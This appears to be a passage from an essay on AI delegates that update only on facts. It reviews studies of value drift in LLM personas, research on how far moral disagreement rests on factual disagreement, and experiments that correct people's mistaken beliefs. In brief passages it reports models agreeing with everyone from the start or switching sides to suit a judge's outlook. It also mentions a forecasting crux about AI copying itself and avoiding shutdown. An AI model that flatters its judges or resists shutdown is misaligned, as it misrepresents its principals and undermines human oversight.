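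If the clerk who sets up K wrongly assumes that opposition to drug-consumption rooms usually comes from exaggerated fear, K will record Ruth's objection as a factual error and correct it. This could harm Ruth by discarding one of her values, yet it would look like facts-only updating, and K could not detect the mistake from her votes.

### Software that sorts disagreements

*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses language models to work out why people with different worldviews disagree about an argument. It first divides a text into its main claim, the stated premises and the unstated assumptions that connect them. It then examines the claim from up to three of six worldviews, such as libertarian, communist or religious-conservative. Each worldview has a written profile listing its core values, definitions of contested words and decision rules.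 The language model gives each worldview's position and the steps that lead to it, then classifies the differences.

| Kind of difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Value conflict | Liberty against equality |
| Definition | "Rights" as freedom from interference, or as a claim to be provided with something |
| Assumption gap | Different empirical or normative assumptions |
| Priority | The same values in a different order |

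Separating definitions from values would help a parliament, which could address a dispute over the word "toleration" before the vote. But a facts-only delegate needs the most help with assumption gaps, a category in which TruthSplit combines empirical and normative assumptions. "The rooms will spread addiction" and "officials should never condone drug use" could both fall into this category, though K may revise only the prediction. The program also keeps the stated premises the same for every worldview, so it isn't designed to find disputes about whether those premises are true.

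Stieger and colleagues asked three philosophy students and 52 other people to try it. The larger group rated the analysis of disagreements 4.07 out of 5 for how well they understood it, but the evaluation didn't test whether the analysis was correct. The three students also scored how important ideological dimensions were to each worldview, and in 39% of cases their scores on a ten-point scale were at least five points apart. All the participants described themselves as centrists, so the people who judged the communist and libertarian profiles were probably neither communists nor libertarians.

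### Language models as delegates

A language model could also serve as the delegate. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament of models that represent moral theories, in which each delegate writes an answer, amends the others' answers and scores the results. They tested only the scoring. Given 40 examples with human scores for each theory, the models scored 20 new ones with 57.3% less error than a simpler method.

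Representing an actual person is harder. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used answers to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, to build profiles of 480 people from twelve countries. A model given a person's profile matched that person's leanings 90.8% of the time when it filled in the same survey. The match fell to 57.4% when the model had to infer one area of life, such as religion or economics, from the others. So a delegate may represent its principal well on matters they have discussed and poorly on anything new. The survey also mixes beliefs with values, since some of its questions about corruption and security are about how things are, so an accurate profile doesn't necessarily show which parts a delegate may update.

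Wang and colleagues then had eight of these simulated people debate for 40 rounds. Two other models scored how faithfully each speaker's statements reflected the assigned profile, with averages of 92 out of 100 on accepting newcomers and 84 on a question about local and universal values. The simulated native-born American and Russian stayed sceptical of newcomers throughout, even though the underlying model was the most welcoming participant when it spoke without a profile.

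A larger experiment had worse results. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,238 characters from the same survey and placed each on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The characters held 3,895 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the program updated a character's memory, including any change in its values. Another model judged which values the characters expressed.

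| Model | Expressed its assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Most characters had the wrong values from the start and kept them, so the low drift is not very reassuring. A delegate that misrepresents its principal in the first debate will probably do so in the last. Moderates fared especially badly. Although 19.8% of characters were assigned middling positions on both scales, the judge found such positions in only 6.6% to 13% at the end. A parliament of such delegates would look more divided than its principals are.

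In a test with 82 characters, removing details such as age, religion and country from the instructions and leaving only the values raised the starting figure to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini. The models may have been playing a stereotype of an elderly farmer or a young student instead of following the values. Characters told to be persuasive were also less faithful, which is a drawback for a delegate whose job is to argue. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

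Smaller studies also suggest that agreeableness is a problem. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models drafted constitutions together, with one assigned to act as an adversary. In two of six model families, the adversary agreed with everyone from the start, before anyone had pressured it. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), debating agents with assigned personalities tended to converge, on contentious topics as much as on milder ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models choosing their own side switched much more often when they knew that the judge's outlook was contrary to their first choice.

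*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) comes closer to showing how a delegate might lose its values. Models that changed their verdict on a moral question sometimes adopted values that previously only their opponent had appealed to. However, these models had not been assigned any values, so the experiment can't show whether an instruction to hold assigned values fixed would have prevented this.

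There is therefore very little evidence on facts-only delegates. These experiments exposed models to other models' arguments, but none supplied new factual evidence and checked whether a delegate's beliefs changed while its assigned values stayed the same. *BeliefShift* (2026) provides part of what such a test would need, a measure that distinguishes belief changes caused by evidence from those caused by a model's own bias. But it applies this measure to how well a model follows its user's beliefs, not to a delegate's terminal values.

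The test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could give a model K's utilities and Ruth's 30%, show it a successful pilot study, and ask how likely the rooms now are to cut deaths. If such pilots are right nine times in ten, the answer should be about 79%. Before and after showing the study, the experimenter would also ask how the model would vote at various stipulated probabilities. Its threshold should stay at 73%. If the threshold fell to 60%, the pilot would have changed the delegate's values as well as its beliefs, even though its vote was right.

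## How much moral disagreement rests on factual disagreement

Updating delegates on facts can settle only the disputes that depend on facts. Good evidence could win K over to drug-consumption rooms, but the same evidence would not be enough if K objected twice as strongly to official toleration of drug use. *Residual disagreement* is the disagreement that remains once the parties share all relevant factual beliefs. If most moral disputes leave little of it, a facts-only parliament has an easy job. If most leave a lot, its delegates will still have to bargain over nearly everything, even after learning a great deal.

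### Two ways to disagree about dinner

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the philosopher Charles Stevenson described two people who have agreed to dine together. One wants a restaurant with music, and the other would prefer one without. They may know the same facts about the restaurants in town, but they can't both get what they want. Stevenson called this *disagreement in attitude*. An argument about which restaurants have music would be *disagreement in belief*.

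Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, because people's beliefs shape their attitudes. Evidence can end such a dispute if the disagreement in attitude depends on the disagreement in belief, but he saw no guarantee that it always does.

Stevenson thought moral convictions were attitudes. *Moral realists* think they are beliefs about moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so two people who contradict each other can't both be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), both sides can accept that moral disputes often arise from different beliefs about non-moral matters, such as what an action will lead to. They can therefore ask how often this happens without first settling what a moral conviction is.

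### The realists' explanation

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that different ways of life explain the variation in moral codes better than the idea that most people perceive objective values badly. Many moral realists reply that much of the variation comes from different views of the facts. *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth 2019) collects several versions of this reply. Richard Boyd held in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions. David Brink claimed only that "many" genuine moral disagreements depend on non-moral ones in 1989, and Russ Shafer-Landau put the share at "a great deal" in 2003.

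Ralph Wedgwood applies the idea to Aristotle, who thought some forms of slavery were just. Wedgwood traces this view to Aristotle's belief that non-Greeks were so inferior mentally that they were better off as slaves. That belief is false, as any educated person can now find out. On this reading, Aristotle's readers today may share his concern for what is good for people without sharing his factual belief or his conclusion.

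Realists also attribute moral disagreement to self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little reflection. The encyclopedia calls a moral disagreement *radical* if it would survive even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for, with all such failings removed. Residual disagreement is a broader category because it includes disagreements that these failings cause. Suppose a landlord believes rent controls are unjust in themselves because that belief suits him. He and his tenants could agree on every fact about housing and still disagree about rent controls, and a facts-only delegate would have to represent his view as it stands.

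### Smyth's critique

Smyth calls the appeal to factual error the *non-moral ignorance strategy*. He argues that it almost always fails for the disagreements that should worry a realist, which concern core convictions such as the equality of races and sexes or the wrongness of cruelty. A factual mistake explains a moral belief only if it produced that belief, and Smyth complains that Wedgwood offers no evidence that Aristotle's factual mistakes produced his moral beliefs.

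One difficulty is that an apparent factual error may be a moral judgment. The French abbot Peter the Venerable seemed to make a mistake about biology when he wrote in the twelfth century that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. But he was addressing Jews directly and trying to shame them, so he can't have thought they were unable to reason. He called them inhuman because they denied that Jesus was the son of God. Smyth concludes that Peter's only relevant factual belief, that Jews denied this, was true, and that the rest was moral condemnation.

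That conclusion seems hasty. Peter also believed that Jesus *was* the son of God, which is a factual claim, and without that belief he would have had no denial to condemn. The example may instead show that some non-moral disagreements are as hard to settle as any moral one.

Smyth's psychological argument is more damaging. Suppose someone says that cockroaches are awful and that we ought to exterminate them. When asked why, they say that cockroaches spread disease. That reason would support the conclusion, but it probably didn't produce it. Cockroaches disgust the speaker, who would want them dead even if they turned out to be clean. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that most moral judgments work this way, with the intuition coming first and the reasons afterwards.

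To illustrate, Smyth supposes that gut intuition explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual beliefs explain the other 25%. If you pick two opposing beliefs at random, the chance that intuition explains both is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that factual beliefs explain both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. In the remaining pairs, correcting the facts would change at most one of the two beliefs.

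The 75% is an assumption, and the multiplication also assumes that what explains one side's belief is independent of what explains the other's. But some topics probably provoke strong feelings on both sides, while others leave both sides fairly calm. If every dispute were wholly one kind or the other, then with the same 75%, a quarter of all disputes would be factual on both sides, about four times Smyth's figure.

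He also asks readers to test themselves on the death penalty. People often argue about whether it deters murder, so their dispute looks factual. Would you change your mind if the other side turned out to be right about deterrence? Smyth bets that you wouldn't, and cites research that finds retributive feelings behind much of the support for executions. (People's guesses about how they would react are weak evidence, and experiments that correct or stipulate the facts test them more directly.)

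Boyd and Smyth contradict each other less than they seem to, because Boyd was writing about the questions of ordinary moral life and Smyth about convictions that whole societies have lacked. A city council spends most of its time on questions of Boyd's sort, but it can't assume that the reasons its residents give are their real ones. Suppose a delegate records that its principal supports executions because they deter murder. If that reason is a rationalisation, the delegate will change sides after reading a study that finds evidence against deterrence, while the principal would have gone on supporting executions.

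### Birds in Arizona and insults in the South

Fieldwork might show whether people who agree about the facts still differ morally. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of Arizona and published his findings in 1954. Hopi children sometimes tied a string to a captured bird and played with it so roughly that it soon died, and adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, for example that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for their suffering. He found none and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes.

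In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams replied that such cases are very hard to establish. Brandt had to show that no difference in belief lay behind the difference in attitude, and an outsider can easily miss a belief that nobody thought to mention. Moody-Adams also denied that cultures are unified enough for a few informants to speak for everyone. Smyth answers that this hardly matters here, since disagreement between individuals is enough to cause the trouble. Her first objection is harder to answer, and it resembles Sen's point that nobody can prove that a value judgment is basic.

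John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for a better case in research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why white men in the American South commit certain kinds of violence more often than those in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute this to a *culture of honour*, in which a man may respond harshly even to a small insult. Many settlers in the South came from herding societies, in Scotland for example, where a reputation for violent retaliation discouraged cattle theft. Doris and Plakias think the disagreement between North and South would probably survive in ideal conditions, because neither side seems to be missing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are tentative about this. A critic can still say that Southerners, or Northerners, have not reflected enough to make their moral views coherent.

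The herding story also shows how facts can cause a disagreement that they no longer settle. Retaliation once protected a family's livelihood, so a herder could have defended it as a means. His descendants may own no cattle and still think that a man who ignores an insult has disgraced himself. If so, the means has become an end, which Harsanyi said often happens. The difference between North and South would then have started with facts about cattle theft, but pointing out that nobody steals cattle now would change very little.

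### Sorting arguments about AI

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorted thousands of disagreements by type, whereas philosophers usually argue from a few chosen examples. The disagreements came from long interviews with scientists, technologists and others on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and produced the final version. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation. They also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

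The guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same person, gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together.

For these pairs, the models looked for incompatible claims in the two arguments and separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the dangers are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent AI is impossible. They clash on seven points, of which three are roots:

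- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became irreversible (a causal claim)
- whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance (classed as a current fact)

The other four, including whether making AI more capable also makes it more controllable, depend on the forecast. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

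Koçak and colleagues did the same for AI's effect on jobs and for AI companionship. The table gives each premise type's average share of root disagreements, with its share of all premises in brackets. If every premise were equally likely to cause a dispute, the two figures would match.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
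| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values and definitions | 15.2% (22.1%) | 6.9% (18.3%) | 40.1% (29.7%) |

On existential risk, values alone account for 11.1% of the roots of disagreement. Guests stated many current facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed about what causes what and what will happen next. The first version of *Why They Disagree*, from December 2025, listed only definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Treating forecasts as a separate type matters to a parliament because a delegate can look up a current fact before the vote but may have to wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right.

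Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that it might, but he thought human company was better. They would still disagree after reading the same study of lonely people. However, this debate had only 65 opposing conclusions, and neither the higher share of value disputes nor the higher share of definitional disputes is statistically significant.

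### What the counts leave out

The guests on one technology podcast don't represent people in general. They are used to arguing about mechanisms and forecasts, and may do so even when their real concern is something else. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable. They didn't check how the models had classified the disagreements.

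A study of what people say could also miss conflicts of value, because guests left evaluations implicit more often than any other kind of premise, at 42.5%. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recovered these premises. But a model completing an argument about extinction will probably add something like "human extinction is bad", which everybody accepts. It is much less likely to recover how many years of medical progress a guest would give up to make extinction slightly less likely, and two people who both dread extinction could differ enormously about that.

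A more basic problem is that many of the conclusions on existential risk aren't moral judgments. "The dangers are manageable" and "permanent control is impossible" are claims about how the world works, so values are unlikely to be the main reason people disagree about them. Values might have played a larger part if the researchers had compared conclusions about what governments should do. In the jobs debate, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but Altman thinks the transition is no cause for concern, while Dalio thinks governments should treat it as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements are causal, and the other two are about values, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help the people it harms.

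The percentages also weight every disagreement equally, regardless of how much it matters. If Altman and Dalio settled both causal questions, they might still disagree just as much because of the two value questions. A pair with nine factual roots and one evaluative root would count as 10% evaluative, even if the evaluative root were enough to sustain the whole dispute. The study gives good evidence that arguments about AI risk that sound like a clash of values are often about mechanisms and forecasts, but it can't show how many of these arguments would end if people agreed on the mechanisms and forecasts.

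### Eight weeks of trying to agree

Even a purely factual disagreement may be very hard to end. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

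The participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because of the public and political response to AI that spring. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, similarly report that in an earlier and larger tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not move either side much.

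Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly close estimates, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, for a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. They differed mainly about how soon such things might happen.

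The participants also looked for cruxes that could be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. A positive finding would widen the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more. A negative finding would narrow it to about 19.

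Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the two groups differ about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each group said it would learn more if its own experts changed their minds than if the other side's did. These differences are not about terminal values, but the participants had no agreed way to settle them.

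Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their view that moral conflict doesn't drive the AI debate. The support is weaker than they suggest. The organisers asked for the probability of a catastrophe, not for a judgment about what to do, so differences in values had little chance to affect the answers. One sceptic said the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

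The project suggests that step 3 of a facts-only parliament, in which delegates update on the pooled evidence, may leave them far apart. The project's participants had pooled most of what they knew, and their estimates still differed more than a hundredfold. The shared-evidence version would leave that gap in place. The common-probability version would have to combine 20% and 0.12% into one figure. Arithmetic averaging gives about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, so the council's choice of formula would lead to very different policies.

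Disputes that experiments can address may be somewhat easier to resolve. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as having learned when each side's theory holds.

### Why there is no single number

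The share of a moral disagreement that is factual isn't well defined, even for two delegates, one vote and known numbers, so Boyd's "almost all" and Smyth's 6% may not be estimates of the same quantity. Before updating, L gave the drug-consumption rooms an 80% chance of cutting deaths and scored them at +7, while K gave them a 30% chance and scored them at −6.5. Of the 13.5 points between them, 7.5 come from the difference in probability and 6 from K's objection to official toleration. By this measure, 56% of their disagreement is factual.

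The result is different if you measure their disagreement by how they would vote. They would vote the same way if they both came to believe 80% (both yes) or 30% (both no). But if they both came to believe 50%, L would score the rooms at +2.5 and K at −3.5, and they would still vote against each other. So the factual share of their dispute depends on whether you measure feelings or votes, and on what the facts turn out to be.

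The factual share of a society's moral disagreement also depends on whom you count. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, describes the usual realist view that ordinary people disagree partly because they are ill informed. Moral philosophers have more time to look up the facts, and they still disagree about abortion, eating meat and capital punishment. A survey of philosophers would therefore probably find a smaller factual share than a survey of the public. Sampson also points out that philosophers agree about a great deal, such as that someone's hair colour is no reason to harm them. Studies of disagreement leave such questions out, although they are part of morality too.

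According to the encyclopedia, philosophers also haven't agreed on what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking. If strong emotion is one, much of the disagreement about the death penalty might disappear in ideal conditions, but it might persist if emotion sometimes helps people see what matters. Until philosophers settle this, any confident estimate of how much disagreement is radical is premature.

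A parliament also has to consider whether the facts will be known before it has to decide. Most of the root disagreements about jobs concern forecasts and causes, and employment figures will gradually settle some of them. A council that can't wait could agree now on what to do if unemployment reaches a certain level, just as L and K could make their deal over the library conditional on the pilot study. Delegates who disagree about human extinction can't make a deal conditional on the outcome, because if the pessimists were right, nobody would be left to carry it out. They would have to tie their agreement to earlier signs. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people looked for such signs over eight weeks, and one of the best they found was a test that might close a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

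## What happens to moral judgments when the facts are changed or corrected

Sorting the premises of a dispute shows what people argue about, but not how many of them would change their verdict if they agreed on the facts. To test this more directly, experimenters either ask people to suppose that the facts are different from what they believe, or tell them the truth about something they have got wrong, and then check whether their moral judgments change.

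An experiment that gives people new or corrected facts can change their factual beliefs, their policy preferences or their values. If Ruth reads a good study of drug-consumption rooms, she may come to think it more likely that they cut deaths (a factual belief). She may start wanting the city to open them (a policy preference). Or she may stop minding that officials tolerate drug use (a value). A new preference alone doesn't show whether her beliefs or her values have changed. Facts-only updating assumes that new beliefs can change preferences while values stay the same, and few experiments measure enough to check this.

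### Supposing that the facts are different

In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991), the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb asked young people to judge acts such as a father spanking his son for misbehaving. Those who approved generally believed that spanking teaches children to behave. When Wainryb asked them to suppose that it doesn't, they tended to condemn it. They presumably wanted the same thing for the child throughout, so their approval depended on their belief about what spanking teaches.

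Elliot Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb took up more divisive subjects in *Judging Social Issues* (1991), including abortion, homosexuality and pornography. The American students they interviewed agreed that killing was wrong, and those who disagreed about abortion tended to disagree about when life begins. That question isn't purely factual, because two students could agree on all the biology and still answer it differently.

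Opinions about the death penalty seem to respond much less to facts. Ellsworth and Ross (*Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, 1983) surveyed 500 people in Northern California, 58.8% of whom supported the death penalty. Respondents generally said their attitude would stay the same if their belief about deterrence turned out to be wrong, which is what Smyth bet his readers would say. They also tended to endorse every argument on their own side, which suggests many had chosen a side first and collected reasons afterwards.

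The contrast may come partly from the questions. Wainryb asked people to judge an act in an imagined world, while Ellsworth and Ross asked them to predict their own attitudes, which is harder. The topics also differ. A father who spanks his son to correct him has one main purpose, whereas a supporter of executions may want both to deter murderers and to give them what they deserve. Someone with both aims can stop believing in deterrence and still have a reason to support executions.

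Later attempts to change people's assumptions have had mixed results. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue that American liberals and conservatives all want to protect the vulnerable from harm but disagree about who is vulnerable. They asked about four groups of possible victims: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. They report that manipulating assumptions about vulnerability changes people's moral judgments. If so, much political disagreement might be factual, although evidence about whether anyone can harm God is much harder to find than evidence about how easily a forest is harmed.

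Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, found no such effect. In one study, liberals and conservatives rated what matters morally while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In another, they read about an American, Iranian or fictional government violating a minority's rights. Neither group's judgments differed significantly between versions. Rampy concluded that intuition drives the judgments. But changing the name of a country may not change what readers believe about minorities or governments, in which case the studies didn't test the effect of a changed belief.

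### The siblings in the cabin

The best-known attempt to remove the factual support for a moral judgment uses a story by Jonathan Haidt. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In 2000 Haidt and two colleagues reported interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia about this and similar stories. Whenever students mentioned a harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. The share who said that what the siblings did was all right rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong.

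Haidt used the term *moral dumbfounding* for cases where people stubbornly hold to a moral judgment and are puzzled to find they have no reasons to support it. If this is common, many moral judgments don't depend on beliefs about consequences, and delegates could learn a great deal about consequences without changing a vote.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had never believed the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping the secret, but only about 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for nobody suffering any bad consequences.

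They then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Twenty-one condemned the act, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they couldn't believe that the siblings and those close to them would escape bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to withdraw them or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

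A third study followed 53 students over a semester. Only 14 believed both that the siblings came to no harm and that an act that breaks a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student in 53 who was truly dumbfounded. Students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the siblings, but this link was no longer significant after controlling for whether they believed the siblings' relationship would suffer.

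These were small groups of students, and the low figure partly reflects how Royzman and colleagues defined a reason. They excluded anyone who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody is harmed, because such a person has a principle to appeal to. About 42% of the 53 students held that view. When the researchers asked them why, about 71% mentioned bad consequences for people in general. The view may therefore rest on a factual belief about what happens when people break moral norms, even though a delegate might record it as a terminal value.

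The same misunderstanding could make Ruth look like a fanatic. Suppose an interviewer tells her to assume that drug-consumption rooms are certain to cut deaths, but she can't believe the chance is above 70% and so still opposes them. An interviewer who thinks she has accepted the assumption will conclude that no evidence could change her mind, even though she would support the rooms if she thought the chance was 75%.

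### Opposed whatever the evidence

Some people say that no evidence would change their minds. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. Of the 803 who gave usable answers, 64% opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and 71% of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called those who agreed absolutists. On a nine-point scale, absolutists rated their disgust at the thought of somebody eating genetically modified food at 5.5 on average, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters.

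Later surveys found even higher figures. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) used nationally representative samples totalling 1,599 people and classified 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France as insensitive to consequences. If their answers are taken literally, these people hold what Sen would call a basic value judgment, and their delegates could ignore every study of whether the food is safe.

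Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, that most supposed absolutists don't understand the question or can't validly answer it. In five studies, they clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it as intended, and absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

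There was a hint of the problem in the original survey, where Scott and colleagues had to exclude 56 people who agreed both that they didn't oppose genetic engineering and that it should be banned whatever its benefits. But the screening in the reply could make absolutism look rarer than it is. An opponent who can't imagine safe modified food may have misunderstood the question, or may be so firmly opposed that the idea seems absurd, and the screening would remove both.

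In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 636 Germans about genetically modified plants. Opponents said whether the plants should be banned however great the benefits and small the risks, and supporters said whether they should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. Opponents gave significantly more absolutist answers. If absolutist answers came only from confusion about the question, one would expect them about equally often on both sides, but the questions aren't equally easy to agree with. Banning a safe and useful plant only loses its benefits, while allowing a dangerous one might kill people, so even a supporter who answers carelessly has good reason to say no.

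Absolutists may also be open to arguments that answer their moral objections. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* that opposition responds specifically to such arguments. Someone who ignores a safety study might therefore listen to an argument that farmers have always altered nature. Under facts-only updating, a delegate could use any facts about farming from that argument but couldn't accept a new view of how much naturalness matters.

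### Correcting a mistake

People can easily reject imagined facts, so correcting their real mistakes may be more revealing. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), the political scientists Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin describe seven survey experiments over eleven years. Non-Hispanic Americans overestimated how many immigrants live in the country. Those told the correct figure lowered their estimates, but their attitudes towards immigration hardly changed.

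Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found a similar gap in two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020). Seeing journalists' corrections of misleading claims by Donald Trump made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about him.

People's attitudes may still depend on their factual beliefs, but not on the ones the researchers corrected. Someone who opposes immigration because they think it lowers wages has little reason to reconsider when they learn that there are fewer immigrants than they thought. A Trump supporter can accept that a speech contained a false statistic and still prefer Trump's tax policy.

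A correction can also be relevant but too small to change a decision. If a study raised Ruth's estimate for the drug-consumption rooms from 30% to 60%, she would still vote against them. A survey question about how strongly she opposed the rooms might show that her opposition had weakened, but a yes-or-no question would not.

Learning the facts sometimes changes people's attitudes. Neuroscience News' *Would you eat genetically modified food if you understood the science* describes research by the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres. After learning the science behind modified food, people thought it less risky, felt more positive about it and were more willing to eat it. Their attitudes may have depended partly on perceived risk. But lessons about genes might also make the technology feel less strange, and people can lose their disgust without learning that the food is safe.

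### Arguing with a chatbot

A conversation, unlike a printed correction, can address a person's own reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that "Buy American" policies make the country richer. ChatGPT had three rounds to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful.

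On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by an average of 1.20 points, and 34% of participants abandoned it or switched to the economists' position. Other participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources biased towards the party they opposed. Among those who saw the strongest version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, agreement fell by only 0.86 points and 22% abandoned the view or switched. These participants also wrote longer and more argumentative replies.

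The drop of 1.20 points may overstate ChatGPT's effect, because every participant discussed a view they had just endorsed, and high ratings tend to fall when people answer again. The effect of the warning doesn't have this problem, since the researchers assigned the warnings at random. Trusting ChatGPT less after learning that its sources lean one way also isn't obviously irrational, and a delegate should do the same if the warning is true.

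Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated which part of such a conversation changes beliefs. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A language model then tried to talk them out of it. The two experiments included 2,193 people and several variations, with these average falls in belief:

| Experiment | What happened in the conversation | Fall in belief |
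|---|---|---|
| First | The model argued with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| First | It gave facts but had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | It kept its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
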